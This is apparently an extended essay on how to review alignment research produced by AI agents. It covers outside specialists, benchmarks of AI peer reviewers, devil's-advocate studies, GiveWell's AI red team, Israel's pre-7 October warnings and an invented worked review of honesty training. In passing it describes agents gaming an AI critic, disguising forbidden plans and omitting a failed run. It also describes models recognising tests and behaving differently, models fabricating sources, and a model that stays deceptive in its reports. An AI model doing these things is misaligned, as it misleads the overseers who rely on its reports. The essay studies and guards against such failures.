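Each of the five classes of error is fairly similar to one found in an older field. The table lists suggested reviewers for each class and the related problems they will already have seen.

| Class of error | Possible reviewer | A familiar case in that person's field |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in code or calculation | Software tester or statistician | A spreadsheet formula that leaves out several rows |
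| Gamed metric | Fraud examiner, or economist who studies performance targets | A hospital that shortens its recorded waiting times by keeping patients in ambulances |
| Missing evidence | Specialist in clinical trials | A drug trial that reports a different outcome from the one in its registered plan |
| Wrong inference from a test to real behaviour | Psychologist who designs tests | Job applicants who give a personality questionnaire the answers an employer wants |
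| Aggregation-level failure | Reliability engineer | Backup generators that a single flood can disable together |

Of the suggestions in this table, only the use of a statistician is supported by a randomised trial, and that trial measured the quality of reporting. The others are based on similarities between problems in those fields and in alignment research. Organisers should test them using planted errors before relying on them.

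Similarities between fields can also mislead reviewers. Toxicologists predict effects in people from tests on small animals, much as alignment researchers predict a large model's behaviour from a small one's. A toxicologist might be far too confident about an alignment result if they overlooked two differences. Toxicologists can draw on a long record of drugs tested first in animals and then in people, and they don't have to worry that a rat, unlike a model, will work out what the experiment is for and change its behaviour. A specialist in clinical trials might instead be too demanding, and insist on a sample of several hundred models when each one is very expensive to train.

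Some of the agents' errors may have no counterpart in other fields. A psychologist would easily understand the problem with the scheming test whose file name revealed its purpose, because people also behave differently when they know what a test is for. But the psychologist would not think to check file names, because human subjects never see them. Outside reviewers may recognise a general danger but miss the form it takes in AI research, so it helps to pair each of them with someone who knows the systems.

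The best person to hire first depends on what the existing reviewers do well. In the invented honesty-training example, the company probably has plenty of good programmers. If it can afford two outsiders, a statistician and a psychologist who designs tests would be a sensible choice, since the claim depends on whether 4 per cent is a typical result and whether the test measures honesty. A reliability engineer would have little to do until the company had many such results and wanted to combine them.

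### Briefing an outsider

An outsider who receives only the paper will spend most of the time on vocabulary, but one who gets a thorough explanation from the researchers may adopt their assumptions. The organiser has to give enough help to prevent silly objections without explaining away the good ones in advance.

It helps to ask each reviewer a narrow question. The psychologist in the example could be asked "What, other than honesty, could have raised these scores?" rather than whether the paper is sound. The statistician could be asked "If the team ran the whole study again, what result would you expect?" Neither question requires knowing how to train a model or suggests which answer the company would like.

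The psychologist's brief could then fit on two pages, with the following material attached:

- a description of what happened, in ordinary words, with a definition of any term that the field uses in an unusual way;
- the test questions, including everything the model saw before and after each one;
- a random sample of 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after it, without scores;
- the instructions that the scoring program follows;
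- a sentence on what the company will do if it believes the result.

The random sample matters because a hand-picked one would reflect what the researchers find typical. Leaving out the scores lets the psychologist judge which answers are deceptive before seeing how the program scored them. The psychologist needs the last item to know how serious an error has to be to count. An exaggeration that would be harmless in an academic paper may matter if the company plans to drop a safety check because of it.

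The brief should also include failed attempts. Coin Insider reports that the cryptographer Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, has urged AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attacks, because knowing what failed helps researchers judge how secure a system is. Likewise, a psychologist would read a successful result differently after learning that the agents tried five other honesty tests and saw no improvement on three of them.

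#### Objections first, explanations later

The organiser can at first hold back the paper's own interpretation of the results and any list of objections that the researchers have already considered. The outsider reads the remaining material and writes down every doubt, however basic. Once the outsider has finished, somebody who knows the systems goes through the doubts with them. As with a rival team, this person should explain facts and not defend the conclusion.

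Suppose the psychologist begins with twelve objections. Four are misunderstandings about how the model works, and three concern checks the team ran but did not describe. Of the remaining five, two are minor, two would need a new experiment, and one is that the test contains no question on which lying would have benefited the model. If the explanation had come first, the psychologist might have heard that this is a standard test and never raised that last objection.

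The organiser should also keep the seven withdrawn objections. If the statistician, working separately, began with one of the same doubts and withdrew it after hearing the same explanation, that explanation is worth checking. It may be right, or it may be an untested assumption that everyone in the field repeats.

Outsiders also need to know they can say a question is beyond them. A reviewer who feels obliged to answer every question on a form will guess, and readers can't tell the guesses from the expert opinions. The form could ask reviewers to mark whether each comment is based on their own expertise, general reasoning, or a colleague's explanation. A comment based on a colleague's explanation should not count as independent support for that colleague's view.

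Before the real review, the outsider could practise for an hour or two on an old case where the company already knows the error. A good case for the psychologist would be an earlier honesty test that turned out to reward evasive answers. If the psychologist finds nothing, the problem may be the brief. The organiser can then ask what was unclear, rewrite the brief and try another case.

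## Using AI models as the opposing reviewers

An outside reviewer who needs a brief, a practice case and a conversation about each objection can review only a few papers a month. AI agents write papers much faster than that, and good referees were scarce even before agents started writing them. Some organisers already use AI reviewers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had models review all 22,977 main-track submissions (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

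AI reviewers are also cheaper than human ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen AI reviewers. Those that ran on commercial models cost between about $0.33 and $2.41 a paper and took from one to 24 minutes. The five human critics in the Red Team Challenge cost $1,660 for one paper. Models also do tedious work that people skip. One scientist in Kim's study was impressed that a model had checked a paper against its source code, which the scientist rarely had time to do.

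### Errors the models find

The best system in Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

In one of the seven omissions that every system missed, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion, along with their preregistration disclosures. A careful referee would have asked about both. An agent's paper that leaves out half of its runs has the same kind of fault. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions of a document. If a log lists every run, an ordinary program that counts them may be more reliable than an AI critic.

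Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so part of their lead may come from commenting more. Litvak also used a model to match comments to errors, and checked only some of the results.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as well as detection. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were misrepresented citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general faults such as methods that do not match the results. Each kind came in three degrees of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differed between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that added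 up to more than 100. The table gives average detection rates, leaving out two small specialised models that found almost nothing.

| Kind of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
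| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The dip in the last row occurs because the subtle general errors were things like typos, which are easier to spot than a mismatch between methods and results. In the other rows, detection mostly rose with severity, but even blatant errors often went undetected.

The best systems did much better than these averages. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61 per cent of the astrophysics errors and 81 per cent of the machine-learning ones. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several companies' models, found 71 and 77 per cent.

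Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29 per cent of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61 per cent when given nearly 6,000 words of instructions, with the same model and tools. It wrote and ran programs to check the papers' numbers only when it had the long instructions. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical had to read the cited papers, and it found 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27 per cent for Claude Code. An organiser should therefore require important checks instead of just making them possible.

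Requiring models to read the cited papers gave no advantage in machine learning, apparently because they already knew much of that literature. But an alignment paper written by an agent may rely on papers that other agents wrote last week. Reviewing models will not have seen those in training, so they will probably have to read them.

For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30 per cent in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Shorter instructions of about 470 words, which only named the four kinds of error to look for, produced most of the improvement in detection. In astrophysics, though, they raised the false-alarm rate for single models to between 17 and 27 per cent.

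Models also made the final decisions about which errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked these decisions for one paper and agreed with 127 of the 132.

The benchmark leaves out missing controls, unsuitable experiments and questions of interpretation because they are hard to score. It therefore mostly tests whether a model can find errors in calculation and consistency, and gives little evidence of whether the model would notice that a test of honesty does not measure honesty. Developers have released stronger models since both benchmarks, so the best detection rates today are probably higher. But stronger models will also be doing the research, and their remaining errors may be harder to find.

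### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Kim and colleagues tested reviewers on faults that nobody had planted. They collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three models review the manuscripts as first submitted. Then 45 scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

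| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of their criticisms were worth making. The second result may be partly due to the rules, which limited the models to five criticisms per paper. The humans had no limit and made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the models, but it could also have helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points has a reason to leave out trivial ones. Significance was also the hardest thing to judge. Two scientists rating the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale agreed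 60 per cent of the time.

The scientists' most common complaint about the models, made 54 times, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. One model, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, when CERN normally keeps that material internal. A human reviewer from another discipline might easily make the same objection. In alignment research, where few such conventions are settled, an objection like this could be useful, and somebody should check whether there is a good reason for the convention before dismissing the objection.

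In another 37 comments, scientists noted that a model had reported something missing when it was in the paper. One model reported that an air-pollution study ignored a known bias, although the authors had described how they corrected for it. Kim and colleagues think the models lost track of material when they had to read many files. AI reviewers can therefore report omissions that don't exist, as well as overlook real ones, as in Litvak's test. An organiser can at least catch the false reports easily, by having a program or a second model search the files for whatever is supposedly absent.

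### What a panel of models adds

Adding a second model usually finds more errors than running the same one again. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, while pooling different models raised the total from 71 to 91. Adding the two commercial review tools brought it to 93.

The models in Kim's study still often repeated each other. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one model with each criticism from another, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3 per cent for two humans. Some of this gap comes from the length of the lists, because the same number of shared points gives a higher percentage when the lists are shorter. If two lists share two points, 2 of 16 pairs match (12.5 per cent) when each list has four criticisms, but only 2 of 81 (2.5 per cent) when each has nine.

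A single model raised 27 per cent of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, and a panel of three models raised 46 per cent. The panel would have raised about 61 per cent if the models had worked independently and all the criticisms had been equally easy to find. It criticised 83 per cent of the specific parts of a paper that the humans had criticised, but often for different reasons.

Giving reviewers different tools may reduce the overlap in their errors as much as choosing models from different companies. Skepthical and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical combined it with other companies' models and a fixed series of checks. On numerical errors in astrophysics, Skepthical found 80 per cent and Claude Code 91 per cent, and their successes were almost uncorrelated, so together they would miss only about 2 per cent. Independence helps much less when each reviewer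 is weak. On citations, the two were just as independent, but Skepthical found only 47 per cent of errors and Claude Code 27 per cent, so together they would miss about 40 per cent.

Pooling reviews from several models cannot reveal an error that all of them miss. In the tests of AI judges described earlier, nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every review relies on the assumption that a standard benchmark measures honesty, adding a tenth model will not reveal a flaw in that assumption, but a reviewer from outside the field or an experiment might.

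A larger panel also gives people more to read. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, though many must have been duplicates. Keeping only the points that more than one reviewer raised would shorten such a list, but Kim's results suggest that it would also discard too many correct criticisms. Of the models' criticisms that a human had also made, 84 per cent were correct, compared with 82 per cent of those that no human had made. The second group, a quarter of the total, would have been lost. Agreement between two models is probably an even weaker sign that a criticism is right, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

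### Whether models go easy on their own work

A model might also overrate research that it, or a closely related model, produced. This differs from a shared blind spot because the reviewer may be able to see a fault and still overrate the work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

Zubeldia and colleagues looked for this bias in their own judges and found no sign of it. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided whether a review had found a particular planted error. A biased judge would have given reviews by its own company's models a higher detection rate than the other judges did. Instead, judges gave these reviews a lower rate, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning.

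Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Both findings may be right, because the judges had different tasks. Zubeldia's judges answered a narrow factual question, which leaves little room for taste. Choosing the better of two pieces of research depends on what the judge values, and a model has presumably already written its own research to suit those values. When Claude agents have done the research, an organiser should probably not rely on Claude for an overall verdict, but could still ask it whether the numbers in the abstract match the results file.

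A developer can test for this bias by planting errors in a paper by its own agents, then having another company's model reword the text without changing the content. If the reviewing model found more of the errors in the reworded version, or gave it a lower score, that would suggest it was more lenient toward writing that resembled its own.

Research agents may also learn to please an AI critic, much as some of Chen's agents tried to disguise forbidden plans. If agents can resubmit a paper until the critic approves it, they can game its approval like any other score. At least one reviewing model should therefore see only the final version, and the agents should never receive its comments while they are still working.

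### A model told to disagree

A model instructed to argue against a paper does the same job as a person assigned to be devil's advocate. Like a rival team that argues only one side, it will object to almost any paper, so each objection needs its own evidence.

An organiser can get closer to genuine dissent by not telling the models to disagree and, as with human reviewers, asking several of them to draw their own conclusions from the raw results before they see the paper. If one reaches a different conclusion from the paper's, its disagreement carries some information, because it could have agreed. An organiser can use this method without settling whether models have beliefs.

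AI advocates do have one advantage over human ones, which is that they have no friendships or careers to lose by objecting.

#### Effects on the discussion

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a model as devil's advocate in 12 groups of four people. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group did two tasks, choosing a candidate for promotion and choosing a contractor. In one of the tasks, the model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the decision was 5.9 on a seven-point scale with the model and 5.3 without it, but people did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing.

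*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups. In half of them, the junior could also send an objection privately to the model, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe than without the AI (3.2 versus 4.3). They watched the seniors dismiss their arguments. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Across the whole experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

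The two papers are probably not independent evidence that AI counterarguments help. In both, the juniors who heard only the model's own counterarguments had exactly the same average safety score and spread, so they were most likely the same 12 groups.

The result for relayed messages is more useful to a review panel. A real person held these objections, but the seniors discounted them because they seemed to come from a machine. A fixed pseudonym would probably protect a junior dissenter better, because everyone would know that a human reviewer was behind it.

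Some of the benefit of an AI advocate may come from its instructions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an experiment in which 45 design students planned a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students only reflected on their work, some read written steps for considering whom the design might upset, and some faced an AI agent that followed the same steps and raised objections on behalf of residents and city staff. Both the written steps and the agent led students to reconsider more and improve their proposals more than reflection alone did. The agent introduced more conflicting viewpoints than the written steps did, and students who used it came up with and discarded more ideas. The study did not measure whether the final designs worked better.

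#### Effects on the answer

None of these three experiments used a task with a right answer, so they can't rule out that livelier or more satisfying discussion led to worse decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hiring task with a right answer. Each of 138 groups of three had to find the best of three job candidates by combining facts that different members held. In two-thirds of the groups, a model that did not know the answer followed the conversation. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

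With the model, 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

That is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate may not have caused it. Nearly every participant also received a summary, and the experiment did not test the three kinds of help separately. The members started with information that favoured different candidates, so they already disagreed somewhat. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the groups with a model sent about 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement. Part of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree on an answer that some of them had already found.

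As in the earlier hidden-profile experiments, the group members together already had all the facts they needed, so a panel whose members all misunderstand what a benchmark measures might not benefit.

#### Dissent among AI agents

AI agents that review a paper together can also agree too quickly. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents that answer difficult medical exam questions. On one set of questions, the agents in two existing systems settled on an answer without real discussion 61 to 64 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues added an agent to challenge the emerging answer, more forcefully when the others agreed quickly and more independently when the case was hard. That share then fell to 17 per cent.

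An agent told to object will almost inevitably reduce silence, so accuracy is the better test. Across nine sets of questions, the new system scored 12.7 percentage points higher on average than DeepSeek-R1, the best of the earlier models. But the system was built on a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 28 per cent on the same questions on its own, against about 45 per cent for the full system. That difference also reflects everything else in the system, including the moderator, the specialist agents and the repeated rounds of discussion. Measuring what the dissenter adds would require testing the same team without it.

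Discussion did not prevent all mistakes either. On the set where silence fell to 17 per cent, 82 per cent of the system's remaining wrong answers came after the agents had discussed the case. Organisers should not take a long and lively argument between AI reviewers as a sign that the reviewers reached the right conclusion.

### GiveWell's AI red team

The best-documented use of AI critics on an organisation's own research has nothing to do with alignment. GiveWell, which researches charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars in grants each year, used models to attack its work on six health programmes between May and September 2025. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) sets out the procedure:

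1. A model searches the academic literature on the programme and writes a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. A second model session receives this summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents.
3. The model lists 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them.
4. It checks whether the report already deals with each one, estimates how much it could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keeps the best 15.
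5. GiveWell's researchers read those and decide which to investigate.

The process takes about 75 minutes of staff time per report, including an hour to read the criticisms. About 15 per cent of the criticisms were useful. In December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised this to about 30 per cent, but it had not systematically retested the process.

GiveWell describes 17 issues worth pursuing across the six programmes, and its staff had not previously considered six of them. One concerned the treatment of malnourished children. Programmes weigh children when they are at their worst and again when they are better, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimates. Each report took 75 minutes of staff time, or about 75 to 100 minutes per new issue, depending on whether the three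 attempts on one programme count as one report or three. This excludes the time spent investigating the issues afterwards.

The 11 issues that staff already knew about were real, but they tested the model rather like planted errors would, because they were not in the documents it received. For a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs, a human team was red-teaming over several weeks, and the model independently raised some of the same concerns about monitoring. GiveWell does not say how many known problems the models missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

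The models failed in fairly consistent ways. They invented sources, even for reasonable concerns. To support one such concern, that free chlorine dispensers might discourage investment in piped water, a model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. The models criticised data that GiveWell did not use. They claimed, with no real basis, that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by "15-25%", perhaps because they could not work with GiveWell's complicated spreadsheets. GiveWell adds in a forum post about the project that the models did not help filter their own criticisms.

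The models were most useful where GiveWell had done the least research. They found studies on syphilis that the staff had not read, but rarely raised anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years. A staff member judged the exercise worthwhile for the less studied programmes but not for bed nets or vaccinations, though without rigorously comparing it with spending the same time on ordinary research.

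Todd, an outside developer, argues in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that better organisation could fix most of these problems. Todd's system gives each agent one narrow topic and a list of the data GiveWell uses. A separate agent checks every source, and another runs the numbers in the actual spreadsheet. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms passed the system's own checks, and the run cost about $30.

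That 90 per cent is not comparable with GiveWell's 15 per cent, because GiveWell's researchers decided which criticisms were useful, while Todd's agents judged one another's work. Todd admits that the agents' standards may have been too lax. His design still addresses the right failures. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which worked better than its original one, but gave no figures.

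GiveWell's researchers could reject 85 per cent of the criticisms in an hour because they had done the original work and knew which data they had used. When agents have done the alignment research, perhaps nobody at the company knows it that well. The people reading the criticisms would then have to look up each disputed point in the logs, or ask the agents and check their answers.

At GiveWell's pace, one person would need about five weeks to put the 166 papers from the automated system described earlier through the same process. The ERROR project would need six years, but even the faster process depends on a few people who can tell a good objection from a bad one. A developer could reduce their load by requiring every AI criticism to come with something a program can check, such as a line of code, a run number or a calculation that gives a different result. Criticisms of what a test means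 rarely come in that form, so people should spend the time saved on reading those.

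## Running the review and getting objections answered

Reviewers can find a serious error and still change nothing if nobody has to answer them. Something like this seems to have happened in Israel in September 2023, when the head of a permanent devil's advocate unit reportedly challenged a mistaken assessment four times in a week.

### Four warnings before 7 October

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. The next year it created a department to argue against its own research division. According to the magazine Al Majalla, this department could see the same intelligence as the researchers it challenged.

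By 2023 the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). INSS, an Israeli research institute, reports in its review of a book about the department (*Intelligence Supervision*, 2024) that an earlier head of Aman had made it a civilian body. Press reports call the department's head an officer but do not give his name or rank.

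On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from a letter that the department's head wrote two months later. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a Channel 12 television report on the letter. He wrote that he had sent papers to all the decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, spoken at an annual intelligence assessment on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day in front of the head of military intelligence.

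He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. This gives a motive and a rough time, but the reports mention no date, place, method or scale. A headline cited by Hanauer and Connell suggests that he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion by more than a thousand fighters. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* overstates his prediction by saying that he predicted an attack, when he wrote of a confrontation in his letter.

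It is not certain that the warnings even existed. Yossi Kuperwasser (2025), in the Hebrew essay *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, writes that it is not known whether the department disagreed with the researchers about Gaza. The main error is better established. Roll (2025) recounts in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that the army's own inquiry found that Aman believed Hamas was deterred and did not use contrary evidence to question this belief. The Jerusalem Post reported that the prime minister was refusing to set up a commission of inquiry, which could have established who received the papers and what they did with them.

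### Why the warnings changed nothing

Al Majalla blames the department's role. Because the department had to contradict a capable intelligence service, it was bound to be wrong most of the time, and senior officials stopped listening. Kuperwasser adds that these officials knew the department did not necessarily believe the contrary views it presented. Nemeth's participants discounted assigned advocates in much the same way. In this case the advocate seems to have meant what he wrote, but his readers could not easily tell a sincere warning from a routine exercise.

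Low standing may also have hurt him. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), the book that INSS reviewed, acknowledges that many people doubted the department's worth, including heads of intelligence research, and finds that the department was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its leader. About two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of the southern front reportedly asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, the job went to the head of the research division's own Palestinian section, who saw no reason to change the assessment. But low standing can't be the whole explanation, since the general had high standing and his request achieved no more than the papers did.

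A firmly held assumption is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger department would have persuaded anyone. They describe how a sergeant in signals intelligence, who was not playing devil's advocate, warned that Hamas was practising an invasion plan that Israel had captured. A senior officer replied that it sounded imaginary. According to Israel National News, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also judged two weeks before the attack that Hamas did not want a confrontation.

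Uri Bar-Joseph's Hebrew essay *Between Two Failures* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that Israel's intelligence would detect an attack in time even if Hamas was not deterred. So someone could have accepted everything the devil's advocate reportedly argued and still felt safe.

Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, trace the assumptions about Hamas to the prime minister's office, and think analysts' warnings never had enough influence to change them. Yet Aman was willing to tell the prime minister things he did not want to hear. Bar-Joseph notes that it sent him four letters between March and July 2023 warning that Israel's internal divisions were weakening its ability to deter its enemies, but Aman didn't apply this reasoning to Gaza.

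All of these explanations may be partly right. Under any of them, the recipients could ignore the papers without giving a reason, and none of the accounts mentions a written reply.

### Rules that force an answer

A review of AI-produced research can require answers to its objections, which the Israeli papers apparently never got. The rules below come from reasoning about one disaster rather than from a trial, and people tend to remember ignored warnings that came true and forget those that were rightly ignored. Still, following the rules takes little effort compared with the research they protect.

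Every serious objection should get a written reply by a fixed date. The reply can accept the objection, reject it with evidence, or name a test that would settle it. After 1973, Aman expected anyone who disagreed with its assessment to write a "different opinion" paper. Kuperwasser says such a paper would have reached senior officers and obliged them to respond, but nobody wrote one before the attack. Objections should therefore get a reply even when the critic doesn't use a special procedure. The devil's advocate's first paper reportedly went out 16 days before the attack, so a ten-day limit would have produced a reply in time.

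Critics need deadlines too. The head of Aman's research division said he had drafted an emergency letter warning that Hamas and others saw an opportunity to attack. According to Hanauer and Connell, he planned to send it after a religious holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday.

When the critic and the research team still disagree after the reply, an arbiter should decide. The arbiter can't be someone whose own work is in dispute, which was the problem with the head of the Palestinian section. The arbiter has to be willing to rule against the authors, as in the Red Team Challenge, and has to understand the evidence or have help from someone who does. Claver, who holds the post described in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, thinks its long-term value depends on the holder learning enough about technology to review complex, data-driven systems.

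The arbiter rules on whether an objection is right, but someone has to act on the ruling. A developer should name one person who can halt the use of a result, and that person should not be the research manager or anyone responsible for meeting a release date. The halt should cover a particular use, such as relying on the result to remove a safeguard, so that researchers can keep testing the method. That use should stay on hold until every critical objection has been answered.

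This person may overrule an objection, but should record the reason and an estimate of the chance that the objection is right. That is only possible if the original claim is precise. INSS reports a complaint, made in the book on Israel's department, that analysts often wrote their arguments too vaguely for anyone to attack. The critics' wording matters too. Hanauer and Connell describe warnings before 7 October that ranged from bare observations to confident predictions of invasion, which made each one easier to dismiss. US agencies attach percentages to their terms, so that "very likely" means a roughly 80 per cent chance.

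Finally, someone should check later who was right. The book would disagree, at least in part, because it counts the department as successful when it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not the department's own view proves correct. It has a point, because a critic of mostly sound work will usually be wrong. But without a later check, nobody can tell a useful critic from one who objects to everything. The check is fair if critics give a probability for each objection. A critic who gives each of 20 objections a 10 per cent chance of being right, and is right about two, has judged well despite being wrong 18 times. Such objections can also be worth pursuing, since a 10 per cent chance of an error that would cost $100,000 justifies spending $2,000 to check for it.

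### A worked review

All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose AI agents have improved the honesty training from the earlier examples and applied it to a company's large model in five separate runs. Before the training, 20 per cent of the model's answers on a hidden test were deceptive. After it, the agents asked each of the five trained versions the same 120 questions. They report that none of the 600 answers was deceptive, and conclude that the method removes deception.

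The model writes 10,000 reports a week about its own work. People check one in ten for deception, which costs $60,000 a month. The company wants to stop these checks based on the agents' paper.

The organiser first asks the research manager to turn the conclusion into a claim that could turn out to be false. They settle on "fewer than 1 per cent of the model's reports in ordinary use will be deceptive", and the manager gives this a 90 per cent chance of being true. The organiser then appoints an arbiter, and the company gives its head of security the power to halt the plan. The review takes 14 days, with everyone's time costed at $150 an hour.

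| Days | Who | What they see | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Two AI reviewers, and an engineer who checks their comments | Paper, code and logs | 6 | $960 |
| 2–4 | Alignment researcher who doubts the method | Code, logs and raw answers, then the paper | 16 | $2,400 |
| 2–4 | Statistician | Results of every run, then the paper | 12 | $1,800 |
| 2–4 | Psychologist who designs tests | Test questions and unscored answers, then the paper | 12 | $1,800 |
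| 5–9 | Red team of two | The trained models and all the files, and later the others' objections | 60 | $13,000 |
| 10–12 | Research team, writing replies | The graded objections | 24 | $3,600 |
| 13–14 | Arbiter | Objections, replies and all the evidence | 16 | $2,400 |
| 1–14 | Organiser | Everything | 20 | $3,000 |

The total is 166 hours and $28,960, including $4,000 of computing for the red team. That is more than Wen's agents cost, so a company could hardly do this for every paper. But it is less than half the monthly cost of the checks, which the company is about to stop because of this one result.

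Each of the three outside specialists privately estimates the chance that the manager's claim is true before seeing the paper or the others' opinions. The statistician says 50 per cent, the psychologist 20 and the alignment researcher 15. They then read the paper and write their objections. An objection is critical if it could change the decision about the checks, major if it would change only what the paper can claim, and minor otherwise. After the reviewers and the red team have finished, the main list has six objections.

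| Objection | Raised by | Severity | Research team's reply | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logs show a sixth training run, with 9 deceptive answers out of 120 | AI reviewer | Major | The run was unstable, so the agents left it out | Upheld, because the agents had no rule for excluding runs |
| No deceptive answers in 600 does not mean a rate of zero | Statistician | Major | Agreed, and the paper will say "below 0.5 per cent" | Upheld, but the new wording is also wrong |
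| The scoring program passes answers that are true but misleading | Psychologist | Critical | Most of the examples are just tactful | Upheld after two more people read the answers |
| The model may recognise the test | Alignment researcher | Critical | The test resembles ordinary work | Partly upheld after an experiment |
| The company's monthly retraining weakens the effect | Red team | Critical | The team needs two weeks to repeat the experiment | Open |
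| Three test questions resemble training examples | AI reviewer | Minor | The result is the same without them | Overruled |

The replies to the first two objections look reasonable only when read separately. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, which for 600 answers is 0.5 per cent. But the omitted run suggests that training sometimes fails. The company will use one trained model, so it needs to know how often a whole run goes wrong, and one of the six did. An arbiter who ruled on each objection separately might have accepted the 0.5 per cent figure.

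The psychologist read 100 answers without their scores and marked seven as misleading. The research team thought four of those were merely tactful. The arbiter gave all 100 to two people who didn't know about the dispute, and both marked five of the seven. The human checkers look for misleading reports, so the objection stays critical.

To find out whether the model recognised the test, the red team hid similar questions in ordinary tasks. The untrained model answered 18 per cent of them deceptively and the trained model 3 per cent. The method clearly reduces deception but does not remove it. When the red team put the trained model through the company's usual monthly retraining, the rate rose to 8 per cent. If the model is deceptive as often in its reports as in these answers, it would produce 300 deceptive reports a week at first and 800 after a month.

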